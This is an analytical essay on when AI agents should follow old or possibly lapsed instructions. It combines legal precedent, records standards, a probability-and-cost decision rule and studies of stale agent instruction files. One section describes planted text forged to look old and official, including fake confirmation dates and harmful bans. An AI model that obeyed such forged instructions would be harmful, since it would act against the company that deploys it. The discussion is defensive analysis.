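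### Instructions with an expiry date

An organization can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance when an instruction will end. In legislation, a provision that does this is called a sunset clause. Hospitals have similar rules for orders that become dangerous when out of date. The periods below come from US federal rules for hospitals and nursing homes, Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and Australia's Legislation Act 2003.

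| Instruction | Time limit | What it takes to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Order to restrain or isolate a violent patient | 4 hours for adults, 2 hours at ages 9 to 17, 1 hour under 9 | Renewal for up to 24 hours in total, after which a practitioner must see the patient before writing a new order |
| As-needed order for an antipsychotic drug in a nursing home | 14 days | The prescriber evaluates the resident again |
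| Canadian declaration that a law applies despite certain Charter rights | 5 years | The legislature makes the declaration again |
| Most Australian regulations | About 10 years | The government makes them again |

The shortest limits apply where the facts change quickly and an outdated order does serious harm. A patient who was violent at noon may be calm by two. Even the four-hour limit on restraint orders is only a maximum, because staff must end the restraint as early as possible. An instruction may therefore stop applying before its expiry date.

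The federal hospital rules also cover drug orders that don't specify a duration or a number of doses. The medical staff must set in advance a reasonable time after which such orders stop automatically. The court in Kosicki had to work out a reasonable time after the dispute arose, but a company could follow the hospital rules and set a time limit in advance for undated permissions in its wiki.

Standing orders let nurses act without asking a doctor each time, for example by giving a flu vaccine to any patient who meets certain criteria. A 2012 federal rule requires medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders to approve these orders and regularly review whether they are still useful and safe. The rule doesn't specify an interval, but a yearly review satisfies the government's guidance to hospital inspectors. Standing orders don't lapse automatically, so patients can still get their vaccines when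 a review is late.

Expiry dates can fail in two ways. A rule can lapse because its supporters fail to renew it, as the ten-year US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons did in 2004. Temporary powers can also become permanent through renewal. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. For a company, automatic expiry seems best suited to permissions for risky acts, such as deleting logs. Regular review would suit a protective rule like the restart ban better, since a missed renewal could leave customers unprotected.

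### Orders from an office

The purge ticket's author has left the company, but in law a company's instructions don't lapse when the manager who gave them resigns. The manager gives orders on behalf of the company, which is the principal. Under the Restatement, the death of an individual principal ends a representative's authority once the representative has notice of it. When the principal is a company, the equivalent event is the end of the company itself.

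In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber explained that staff in modern organizations obey impersonal rules and the offices those rules create, and owe obedience to an officeholder only within the limits of the office. An order from the head of operations therefore stands until someone with the power to change it does so. But if the head of operations had no authority over financial records, an order to delete them was never valid.

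An order can even outlast the office that issued it. In 1874, Congress abolished the assembly that had passed the Washington restaurant laws, a year after the second of them passed. The laws survived because Congress expressly kept existing laws in force unless they conflicted with the new arrangements. Companies seldom write such a clause when they reorganize. If the operations team no longer exists, an agent should find out who took over its responsibilities and ask them about its rules.

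Some instructions are personal, though. An engineer repairing a server might write "tell me before you restart this server". Once the engineer has left, nobody can follow the instruction literally, and it either lapsed when the repair ended or passed to whoever now looks after the server. An agent could do without the author's name if it knew what job the author had held and whether the instruction belonged to that job.

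### What makes a record reliable

ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, describes the qualities of a record that people can treat as authoritative. In the 2016 edition of its first part, there are four:

- **Authenticity:** the record is what it claims to be, and the stated person created or sent it at the stated time.
- **Reliability:** its contents are a full and accurate account of the event. Someone with direct knowledge, or a system in routine use for that work, should create it at the time or soon after.
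- **Integrity:** it is complete, and nobody has altered it without authorization. Any permitted additions are visible and traceable.
- **Usability:** people can find it, read it and connect it to the work that produced it.

The purge ticket could meet all four requirements and still be stale. Archives keep cancelled orders because a company may later need to show what its rules were on a particular date. Better record-keeping can therefore expose an agent to more stale instructions, unless the archive also marks which ones no longer apply.

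ISO 15489 is more directly useful on deletion because it requires current authorization to destroy records, and the payment logs are records of the company's business. An organization normally grants this authorization through a schedule that sets how long to keep each type of record. An agent should therefore look for the schedule before relying on a ticket. Here, the schedule would presumably contain finance's twelve-month rule.

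### Chesterton's fence

When nobody can explain an old rule, people often cite a passage from G. K. Chesterton's *The Thing* (1929). A reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses to allow this until the first one has found out what the fence was for. Chesterton reasons that somebody took the trouble to build the fence, so there was probably a reason, and a person who can't see the reason can't judge whether it still holds.

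The argument supports the restart ban. An agent's failure to see the point of the ban is weak evidence that it has none, since the reason could be a contract with a bank or an outage that happened before the wiki existed. The argument also counts against the purge ordered in the ticket, even though that purge is itself an old rule of unknown purpose. Someone may be keeping the logs for a reason the agent can't see.

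Chesterton's argument suggests that a rule probably had a reason, but that reason may have been bad or may no longer apply. The argument also doesn't limit how long to search for the reason. If everyone who knew it has left, applying the argument strictly would mean keeping the fence forever, however much traffic it blocked. It is more workable to match the effort to the harm a mistake could do, perhaps with a quick search before ignoring a naming convention and a message to the operations team before a daytime restart.

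### Where the comparison with an agent breaks down

The test for actual authority also suits AI agents well. An agent can ask what the company would want today, given everything it has said and done, and treat the ticket as one piece of evidence. It can also use disuse as evidence, but as cautiously as the Scottish and West Virginian tests require. A build-up of old logs would be stronger evidence that the instruction had lapsed if the people responsible for the server had known that the purges had stopped and chosen not to resume them.

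Courts are much harder to replace. They hear both sides and have months to decide, and they still disagree. In the Thompson case, one court held that Congress had repealed both Acts, the next upheld only the later one, and a third found both unenforceable. The Supreme Court upheld the later Act but did not decide the status of the earlier one. An agent has to decide in minutes, often with nobody to argue for the finance department, so it has more reason to look for a step it can undo.

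The law's presumption that old rules continue also depends on formalities that tickets lack. A legislature votes on a statute and publishes it, and bodies like the Law Commission look for obsolete statutes to repeal. Anyone with an account may be able to write a ticket, and often nobody goes back to close it. An agent should therefore presume less strongly that an old ticket still applies than a Scottish judge does with an old Act.

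The rules about notice exist largely to be fair to people. A representative who hasn't heard of a revocation keeps the authority to act, and the court in Neely worried about punishing someone who had no warning. An AI agent doesn't need protection from unfair punishment, and the logs would be lost whether or not it knew of finance's decision. An agent can also search a company's policies faster than an employee can, so it has less excuse for missing one. But an agent that learned of the policy on Monday may start Tuesday's session without knowing it unless the agent or someone else has recorded it.

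Human representatives have a reason to check that they still have authority, because they may have to pay for the damage or lose their job if they exceed it. An AI agent has no money or career to lose, and the company, its customers or the developer bear the losses from its mistakes. Its caution has to come from its training and from the limits people put on its tools, such as a server setting that blocks the deletion of payment logs until someone in finance approves.

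## A decision rule based on probability and cost

Judges accept that authority weakens with time, but they seldom say by how much. An AI agent could make the same judgment with a short calculation that combines the chance that an old directive still holds with the harm of being wrong. The numbers below are illustrative rather than measured, and a company could reasonably choose different ones.

### The probability that a directive is in force

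Let *a* be the probability that a directive's author had the authority to issue it, and *s(t)* the probability that a valid directive has survived the *t* years since someone last confirmed it. The probability *p* that the directive is in force is then:

*p* = *a* × *s(t)*

The simplest assumption about survival is a fixed half-life, the time in which half of all valid directives lapse. With a half-life of *h* years, *s(t)* = 2^(−*t*/*h*). Suppose there is an 80% chance that whoever wrote the purge ticket had authority, such directives have a half-life of two years, and nobody has confirmed this one for three years. Then *s* is 2^(−1.5), or about 0.354, and authority decay has reduced *p* from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.354, or about 0.283.

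A fuller version of the rule would include the chance that the directive applies to the task. If the agent thought there was only a 50% chance that "the log directory" in the ticket was the one it was looking at, it would halve *p*.

### The costs of three actions

The agent can follow the directive, ignore it or check it. Following a directive that is not in force does harm *F*. Ignoring one that is in force does harm *I*. A check costs *c* and, for now, always gives the right answer. The expected costs are:

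- **Follow:** (1 − *p*) × *F*
- **Ignore:** *p* × *I*
- **Check:** *c*

Wrongly purging the logs destroys records that the company can't replace, so let *F* be 100. Wrongly keeping them only wastes disk space, so let *I* be 5. For the restart ban, wrongly obeying means waiting needlessly until evening, so let *F* be 2. Wrongly restarting at eleven in the morning interrupts customers' payments, so let *I* be 100. Asking a colleague has a cost of 2. Both directives have the same *p*, 0.283, so only *F* and *I* differ.

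| Directive | Follow | Ignore | Check | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purge the logs (*F* = 100, *I* = 5) | 71.7 | 1.4 | 2 | Leave the logs alone |
| Don't restart in business hours (*F* = 2, *I* = 100) | 1.4 | 28.3 | 2 | Obey the ban |

Although the agent doubts both directives equally, it should obey the ban and ignore the other directive. The ban has probably lapsed, but obeying it has very little downside.

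Under these formulas, following beats checking when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*F*, and ignoring beats checking when *p* is below *c*/*I*. For the purge order, these thresholds are 0.98 and 0.4. Since *a* is only 0.8, the agent would never delete the logs based on the ticket alone, even on the day somebody wrote it. For the first two years, while *p* is above 0.4, it would check, and after that it would leave the logs alone. For the restart ban, a check that costs 2 is never worthwhile, because obeying can't cost more than 2. The agent should obey until *p* falls below about 0.02, which takes almost eleven years at this rate of decay.

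Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease from the risks and benefits of a test and a treatment. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one and order the test in between. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the upper threshold for AI agents that must either act on their own prediction or refer the decision to a person. That threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of referral to the cost of an error, which has the same form as 1 − *c*/*F*.

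The agent treats the two directives in opposite ways because their costs differ, so the same treatment doesn't suit every order and every ban. If a full disk has already stopped payments and only a restart will help, wrongly obeying the ban might cost 100, as much as wrongly ignoring it. The expected cost would then be 71.7 for obeying, 28.3 for ignoring the ban and 2 for asking, so the agent should ask. Moving old logs to another disk is less dangerous than deleting them. If the worst result is an inconvenience that costs 1, the expected cost of moving them is about 0.7, half that of doing nothing.

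### What a check is worth

In decision theory, the "value of information" is the benefit of learning an uncertain fact before making a choice. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites work on the idea by Schlaifer in 1959 and Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961. In the purge case, the best action without a check costs 1.4, so even a perfect answer can't save more than that, and a question that costs 2 isn't worth asking.

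New evidence can change this. Suppose the agent looks in the log directory and finds no file older than last Friday, which suggests that the purge is still going on. The strength of this evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the directive is in force than if it isn't. Suppose the ratio is only 4, because an automatic job could go on deleting logs long after the company had dropped the directive.

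To update *p*, the agent converts it to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back. The odds rise from 0.283/0.717, or 0.394, to 1.58, so *p* rises to about 0.61. The expected cost is now 38.8 for following the order, 3.1 for ignoring it and 2 for checking. The agent should therefore ask about the purge order rather than delete anything, even though the evidence supports the order.

A fixed confidence level, such as "ask if less than 80% sure", would miss these differences because it ignores what is at stake. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with an agent that estimated how much each possible question would improve its final decision and asked only if the gain exceeded the cost of asking. The agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping.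 But the researchers set the value of a correct answer in advance, such as 1 for guessing an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease, and a company's records rarely include such values.

Some checks cost much less than asking a colleague. If a search for the company's retention schedule costs 0.5, it is worth doing for both directives, since the best alternative for each costs 1.4. The answer may also help with later tasks. If the agent records who confirmed the rule and when, a question that costs 2 could save at least that much by the second time the rule comes up.

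An agent that finds many directives also has to choose which ones to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave AI models six saved notes and let them inspect the sources of two. One note banned a discount that had become a tempting response to a competitor's price cut, but a newer record had withdrawn the ban. The models looked up the ban's source in about 20% of trials and obeyed the withdrawn ban in 77.3%. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on the ban, the share of decisions that matched the current record rose by 74 percentage points.

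That intervention relied on knowing which note was stale, and an agent wouldn't know that. But in a further experiment, a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that limit a possible action achieved a similar gain. The instruction fits with value of information, because an answer about a ban is most useful when the ban blocks something the agent would otherwise do.

### Starting the clock at the last confirmation

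In the formula, *t* is the time since the last confirmation, because that is when anyone last knew the directive was in force. Suppose somebody wrote the restart ban ten years ago and the head of operations confirmed it six months ago. With a half-life of two years, the ban's survival probability is 3% counting from the date of writing and 84% counting from the confirmation. The second figure makes more sense because the ban can only have lapsed in the past six months. The confirmation also removes most of the doubt about authority, which raises *a*.

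A confirmation has to come from someone who knows the rule and has the power to keep or cancel it. An edit elsewhere in the same file doesn't count, because outdated lines in software projects have survived repeated edits. Reading a rule doesn't confirm it either. The memory software *Zengram-Lite* (2026) raises a fact's confidence when the agent sees it again or someone validates it, so a wrong rule could gain confidence just because agents keep finding it. Signs that people still follow a rule are evidence and should change *p* through a likelihood ratio, but they shouldn't reset the time since its last confirmation.

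### Why one decay rate is wrong

A single half-life assumes that all directives lapse at the same rate, but a note about a temporary server and a rule about customers' payments probably don't. If an organization starts with equal numbers of two kinds of valid rule, one with a half-life of six months and the other with a half-life of eight years, then after three years 1.6% of the short-lived rules and 77% of the long-lived ones are still in force. About 98% of the surviving rules are long-lived.

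Half of the rules in this mixture lapse within about a year and a half. An agent that assumed every rule had this half-life would make the errors below.

| Time since confirmation | Actually in force | Estimate from one half-life of 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 73% | 79% |
| 3 years | 39% | 25% |
| 10 years | 21% | 1% |

The agent would trust recent rules slightly too much and old ones far too little. It would dismiss almost every ten-year-old rule, although a fifth of them were still in force.

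This effect is well known in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) discusses released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. The rate could fall even if each person's risk stayed constant. If some people have a higher risk than others, they tend to reoffend and leave the count sooner, so the average moves toward the lower rate. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes the same pattern in aircraft failures. Each plane's failures fitted a constant rate, but the pooled data showed a falling rate because the planes' rates differed.

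A directive confirmed when it is old is therefore more likely to stay in force than one confirmed when it is new. A new directive from the mixture has a 39% chance of lasting three years. One confirmed when it is already three years old has a 76% chance of lasting another three, because it is almost certainly one of the long-lived kind. Elapsed time should still be counted from the last confirmation, but the directive's age at that point helps determine how quickly confidence in it should fall.

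Medical guidelines offer evidence that real directives go out of date at different rates. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) followed 1,182 recommendations from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. Half of the drug recommendations had changed or been removed within 335 days, compared with 775 days for other treatments. These figures include minor edits, such as corrected links, so a changed recommendation was not necessarily wrong.

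Predicting which directives will last is harder. The ACC (2014), an American association of heart specialists, reports that guideline writers kept 90.5% of strong recommendations based on several randomized trials but only 73.7% of those based on opinion. But McFarlane and colleagues found that COVID-19 recommendations based on consensus lasted longer than those based on quantitative evidence. New trial results were probably arriving fast enough to soon supersede earlier ones. A company would do better to estimate half-lives from its own history of similar rules.

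The wording of a directive may suggest whether it is temporary. "We're purging the logs on Fridays" sounds more temporary than "we purge the logs on Fridays". *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to save such statements removed the difference in 210 of 381 matched pairs, for example by turning "I am working at" a company into "works at". The opposite change never occurred. An agent that saves a directive should therefore keep the original words.

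Some memory software gives facts less weight as they age. *Springdrift* (2026) has a default half-life of 30 days for every fact, while *Fortunate Recall* (2026) sets half-lives of 4 to 19 days depending on the kind of fact. Either would reduce the weight of a three-year-old safety rule to almost nothing.

Even a separate half-life for each kind of rule assumes that a rule's risk of lapsing stays constant as it ages. *Impermanent institutionalization* (Schulz, 2003) discusses studies in which the longer a rule had gone unchanged, the less likely organizations were to revise it and the more likely they were to suspend it. Schulz's simulation suggests that this may happen because organizations tolerate an outdated rule until it is beyond repair. So a long period without edits could mean that a rule is sound or that everyone has given up on it.

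### Unknown probabilities and costs

An agent can use this calculation without knowing *a*, the half-life or the costs precisely, because it only needs to know which side of a threshold *p* is on. Nobody can estimate *p* as precisely as a figure such as 0.283 suggests, but the agent should obey the restart ban whether *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. For the purge order, it should leave the logs alone at any value below 0.4, and it would have to overestimate *p* by about 0.7 to delete them by mistake.

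Errors in the costs can matter more. If the agent doesn't know that finance needs the logs, it may put *F* at 3 instead of 100. Once the evidence of recent purges has raised *p* to 0.61, the expected cost of following would appear to be only 1.2, and the agent would delete the logs. An agent may also know the cost of only one kind of error. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes exercises in which a model must recognize that it can't compare two actions in that situation. The agent should then find out the missing cost or choose a step it can undo.

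Current models don't reliably behave as the formulas recommend. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models the accuracy of a prediction and asked whether to act on it or refer it to a person. Some models began to prefer acting when the accuracy was about 54%, and others only when it was above 91%. The models' implied estimates of their own accuracy were also unreliable, averaging between 76% and 97% when their actual accuracy was 75% to 80%. Two agents built on different models could therefore act differently on the same ticket.

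### Copies that look like confirmation

Suppose an agent finds the purge order repeated in a wiki page, an onboarding guide, a checklist and a saved memory. If each were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, *p* would rise from 0.283 to 0.99, and the calculation would favor deleting the logs. If all four were copies of the ticket, *p* should stay at 0.283. Newsrooms face the same problem with syndicated stories, and *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that their two-source rule counts independent sources, not publications.

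Many cases lie between these extremes, such as an onboarding guide whose author copied the ticket but also asked a colleague about it. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for sources with related errors, in which *k* sources are worth *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.6, the four documents are worth about 1.4 independent ones. This would put *p* at around 0.74, well short of the 0.98 needed to delete anything, though the estimate is rough because the formula assumes normally distributed errors.

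Telling an agent to count each source once doesn't always help. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources, along with this instruction. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they discarded useful evidence. When each source's reports were exact copies, the instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers. An agent therefore has to look for signs of copying, such as identical wording or the same mistake in two documents.

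### Wrong answers and tired people

The calculation so far assumes that a check always reveals the truth, but people often leave things out. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that planned routes and staff schedules for people who knew facts missing from the records. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. The agents' questions were also poorly targeted, uncovering 39% to 52% of the facts that affected the best plan and nearly as large a share, 32% to 41%, of similar facts that made no difference.

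The study had only 19 human participants and didn't ask about old rules, but its figure shows how much an unhelpful answer could matter. In the purge order example, with *p* at 0.61, leaving the logs alone cost 3.1 and asking cost 2. If 43% of questions produce no useful answer, and the agent then leaves the logs alone, the expected cost of asking rises to 2 + 0.43 × 3.1, or 3.3, so asking is no longer worthwhile.

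A mistaken "yes" does more damage. If the purge order has lapsed, even a 3% chance that the person asked approves it anyway cancels the benefit of asking. The employee who wants disk space could easily make that mistake. Asking the finance department is much safer, so the value of a check depends heavily on whom the agent asks.

An agent that asks questions often is more likely to get bad answers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and some did this to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds that people who reviewed code written by agents approved more of it over time while commenting 28% less. Growing trust could explain some of the extra approvals, but the drop in comments suggests reviewers were also looking less closely.

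The cost *c* is therefore not fixed. Fifty questions at 2 each cost as much as losing the logs, and by the fiftieth the answers may be of little use. An agent can reduce the burden by searching the records first and combining related questions. It should also be careful about treating an approval as a confirmation that resets the instruction's age. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) observes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, not a real preference.

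### Text written to look old and official

Planted text is a different problem because its author can choose the features the agent uses to estimate *p*. A forger can add an official heading or a former manager's name, so such features have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change *p*. However, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing authenticates the claim. The agent should base *a* on evidence that is harder to forge, such as the wiki's edit history and its list of people who can change the page.

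Decay gives some protection, since an order that looks old has a low *p* unless someone has confirmed it. A line such as "last confirmed in March" would defeat that protection if the agent believed it, so the confirmation date should come from a system that whoever wrote the order can't edit.

The calculation also treats *p* and *F* as unrelated, but in planted text they are related. Someone who wants to hurt the company will choose very harmful orders, so a large *F* is a reason to lower *a*. This hardly matters in the purge case, because the agent already needs to be 98% sure before it deletes anything.

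Planted bans are more of a problem, because an agent that obeys the restart ban at a probability of 3% would also obey many false bans. One unnecessary delay costs at most 2, but fifty would cost up to 100. Some bans that sound cautious are dangerous to obey, such as an order never to install security updates, so the agent should estimate *F* from what the ban prevents, not from how careful it sounds. When the agent obeys a doubtful ban, it should tell the employee which page it relied on, so that someone with authority can lift the ban.

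## How often written instructions go out of date

To use the survival formula, an agent needs some idea of how quickly instructions lapse. Much of the evidence comes from software projects, because version control keeps dated copies of the instructions and the code, so researchers can see when the two stopped matching. Most studies count references to items such as folders or functions, since a program can check whether those items still exist.

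### Counting broken references

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, took a random sample of 356 public repositories that contained instruction files for AI agents. (A repository holds a project's files and their history.) They ran an existing checker called DOCER, which works in three steps:

1. It picks out text in the current instruction file that looks like the name of a function, file or other piece of code.
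2. It searches for each name in two versions of the code, the one from when somebody first added the instruction file and the latest one.
3. It flags a name as stale if the old code contains it and the latest code doesn't. It discards names that appear in neither version.

DOCER flagged 230 references, or 1.27% of the 18,048 it could find in the old code. They appeared in 82 repositories (23.0% of the sample), and the typical affected repository had only one. In a Microsoft project, for example, the instructions still named a software library that the code no longer used.

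DOCER misses some stale references because it compares the latest code with the code from when the instruction file was created. Suppose a team creates the file in January, adds a line about a new function in May and deletes the function in July. The function is in neither version, so DOCER discards the name. It also raises false alarms, mostly when an ordinary word in the instructions also appeared in the old code. One of the researchers checked 50 flagged references by hand and judged 32 genuine, 12 false and 6 unclear. If the same share of all flagged references (64%) were genuine and every affected repository had just one, the 23.0% would fall to about 15%. Treude and Baltes treat 23.0% as a sign that the method works, not as a precise estimate.

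Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 references to files and folders in the instruction files of 3,227 projects. Their program couldn't find 5.3% of the paths. In a sample of the missing paths, only 42% were real errors, and many of the others were examples or paths outside the repository. They estimate that 2.2% of all references were wrong, compared with 3.5% in READMEs, the introductory pages that projects write for people.

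Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, gives a much higher figure. The study covered 452 of the most popular public repositories. In the median instruction file that named any paths, between 9.5% and 22% of those paths did not exist, depending on what counted as a reference. Gholinejad, who also presents a tool for keeping such records current, warns that a missing path doesn't necessarily mean the instruction is wrong. Ghimire and Damian's sample suggests that more than half of missing paths may be harmless.

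### How soon references break

Ghimire and Damian also tracked 44,732 references that were correct when written. Over a median of 1.7 months, 2.6% went stale, or about 1% per month. At a constant rate, half would be stale after nearly six years, but less than two months of data is weak evidence for a forecast that long.

References may not go stale at a constant rate. Of those that went stale, half did so within 20 days, and only 16% lasted more than three months. Ghimire and Damian conclude that references tend to break early, perhaps because teams are still reorganizing the code when they write the file. But the short follow-up exaggerates this pattern, since a reference that would have broken after a year had little chance of being counted. References in sections about a project's structure went stale about half as often as those elsewhere, which is another reason not to use a single half-life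 for every line.

When a reference went stale, maintainers usually fixed it immediately or left it alone. They had removed or corrected 61% of the stale references by the end of the study, mostly in the same update that changed the code. The other 39% were still there, and half of those had been wrong for at least 59 days.

Xu and Wu report two errors that were corrected within a month. Supabase's file with the outdated React advice stayed wrong for 13 days. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's repository for Codex, its coding agent, contained an instruction to update a document that somebody had already deleted. We know how long each error lasted only because a maintainer eventually corrected the file. Unnoticed errors have no end date, so cases like these make stale instructions look shorter-lived than they are.

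### Documentation written for people

Researchers have studied READMEs and wikis for longer than instruction files, and some of the errors they found lasted for years. In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) ran their tool, DOCER, on the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of the projects it could assess, 28.9% had at least one outdated reference to a code element at the time. Of 800 projects whose full history they analyzed, 82.3% had contained one at some point.

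References that were outdated at the time of the study had been outdated for an average of 4.7 years. That average overstates how long a typical error lasts, because errors fixed within a week are rarely present when researchers take their snapshot. Of the errors that maintainers fixed, about 45% were gone within a month.

The share of projects with outdated references also differs greatly between groups of projects. Only 5.4% of Google's projects had one, and Tan and colleagues think this may be because those projects are smaller and easier to keep up to date. An agent that moves between companies might therefore need a very different starting estimate.

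Outdated documentation seems more common in surveys of developers. Tan and colleagues cite surveys from 2003 and 2005 in which more than two-thirds of participants believed their system's documentation was outdated. They also cite a 2017 survey in which 93% of the open-source contributors surveyed had seen incomplete or outdated documentation, though the question didn't separate the two. These answers are compatible with a low error rate per line, because a manual with two wrong pages out of a hundred is still outdated to someone who needs one of those two.

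Comments in code go out of date too. Tan and colleagues cite a large study that traced mismatches between comments and code to causes such as refactoring, in which developers reorganize code without changing what it does.

### Files that nobody changes

Another way to look for neglect is to count edits to a file. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies and found that developers never changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files after adding them.

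This figure is easy to misread. Only 217 of the repositories contained any such files, and the 1,046 files included reusable commands and descriptions of specialized agents as well as instruction files. The researchers tracked changes for about 14 months, so a file added near the end had only weeks to change. They also didn't check whether the files were correct. A file may stay the same because nothing it describes has changed, and a line such as "Run the tests before you commit" could be right for ten years without an edit.

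Studies of public repositories report fewer untouched files. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from projects that use coding agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covered 22,854 popular and active repositories, about a quarter of which had instructions for agents.

| Study | What it covered | Never changed after creation |
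|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration files at 27 companies | 73.8% |
| Ghimire and Damian | Instruction files in open-source projects | 38% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Instruction files in projects that use coding agents | 33% to 41%, depending on the tool |
| Zarzycki | All of a popular project's main agent instructions, taken together | 18.2% |

Some of the variation comes from the method, because Zarzycki treats a project's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one set and counts an edit to either as a change. Popular projects also have more people who might notice a mistake. The 73.8% figure doesn't describe instruction files in general.

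An edited file isn't necessarily correct either, as the cases from Mehtiyev and colleagues showed.

### Edits mostly add lines

When people do edit instruction files, they mostly add to them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 updates made after the files were created. Of these, 66 added instructions, 32 changed existing ones and 19 deleted some, with some updates doing more than one of these. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same imbalance in section headings. People added more headings than they deleted in all 16 categories of content. For example, they added 959 headings about building and running the software and deleted 239.

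In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's recorded life. The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it.

That decline has at least two possible explanations. Short-lived instructions may disappear first, which is the mixture effect from the previous section, or maintainers may forget why they added a line and then be afraid to remove it. Chakrabarti tested a statistical version of the first explanation and found that it fitted the data worse than a constant rate of deletion did. A model in which maintainers gradually forget their reasons fitted best, but this evidence is indirect because nobody asked the maintainers what they remembered.

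If the second explanation is right, a line's long survival is weak evidence that it is still in force. Deletion can also be equally weak evidence that an instruction no longer applies. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of the file, and someone rewriting that much may not have considered each line separately.

### Why broken references say little about lapsed authority

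A reference checker would not flag the purge ticket. The line mentions only "the log directory", so the program has no path to look up. An exact path would not help, because the directory still exists and the server's files contain no record of the finance department's decision.

An instruction can also remain correct after the code it mentions is gone. Tan and colleagues reported suspected errors to 15 Google projects. Four responded positively, four said the reports were false alarms and seven hadn't replied. In one false alarm, developers had removed a setting from the code, but some users still needed the documented instruction to install the program in the right place.

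Rules can conflict with the code from the beginning. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use other parts or outside libraries. They confirmed that 33 of these rules, or 18%, were already broken when they were written, usually by older code. Their automatic check found only four that held at first and were broken later. One team had banned a library called MUI, explaining "we are actively removing it". When the team wrote this rule, the code broke it in 132 places. By the end of the study, that had fallen to 74. An agent that took the 132 violations as proof that the team had abandoned the rule would have been wrong, because the team was still removing the library.

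In Ghimire and Damian's data, maintainers removed 4,776 references to files and folders that still existed, about four times the number that went stale. They may have removed some because the team no longer wanted the instructions, and others just to tidy up. A program that only checks whether a path exists can't distinguish these cases.

Comparing two instruction files also may not show whether one is out of date. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different files in the same project, and 16.1% of the pairs gave different guidance. In Dawarich, a location-tracking app, one file recommends Prettier for checking code formatting and the other requires Biome. One file may be out of date, or the maintainers may have wanted different tools for different agents.

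Instruction files seldom help a reader judge whether a rule still has a purpose. Zarzycki used AI models to label their statements and estimates that 74.0% of directives come with no reason. Only about one project in ten cites an incident or other evidence for any of its rules. Shanto and colleagues found information about owners or contacts in about 19% of files on average, so an agent often can't tell from the file whom to ask.

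None of these studies measures how quickly a company's tickets or policies go out of date. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that their method can't detect rules that companies keep in wikis, training material for new staff or review checklists. Tan and colleagues did include wikis, but only those of public software projects, and they checked whether the code named in them existed, not whether anyone still wanted the instructions followed.

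The rate for file references is therefore the wrong one to use in the survival formula for the purge order. At that rate, about one in a hundred per month, the order would have a 70% chance of surviving three years, instead of the 35% in the earlier example. With the same 80% chance that its author had authority, the probability that it is in force would rise from 0.283 to 0.56. The recommended action would then change from leaving the logs alone to asking a colleague, based only on how often programmers move folders. To estimate a suitable rate, researchers would have to show a sample of old orders to the people now responsible for them and ask which ones they would still give.

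## Experiments with outdated instruction files

An outdated instruction does harm only if an agent acts on it. In 2026, three groups of researchers gave coding agents instruction files or written standards that conflicted with the code, and recorded what the agents did. Software projects suit such tests because researchers can control both the code and the instructions, and a program can check which one an agent followed.

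### A written standard against working code

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, built a small project with ten written engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md, such as how to store amounts of money, record times and name functions. The project's existing code also contained examples of how to do each of these things, so the researchers could make the file and the code agree or disagree.

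In each trial, an agent wrote twelve new pieces of code, one after another. Over ten trials in each of three conditions, agents chose between a better practice and a worse one 3,385 times.

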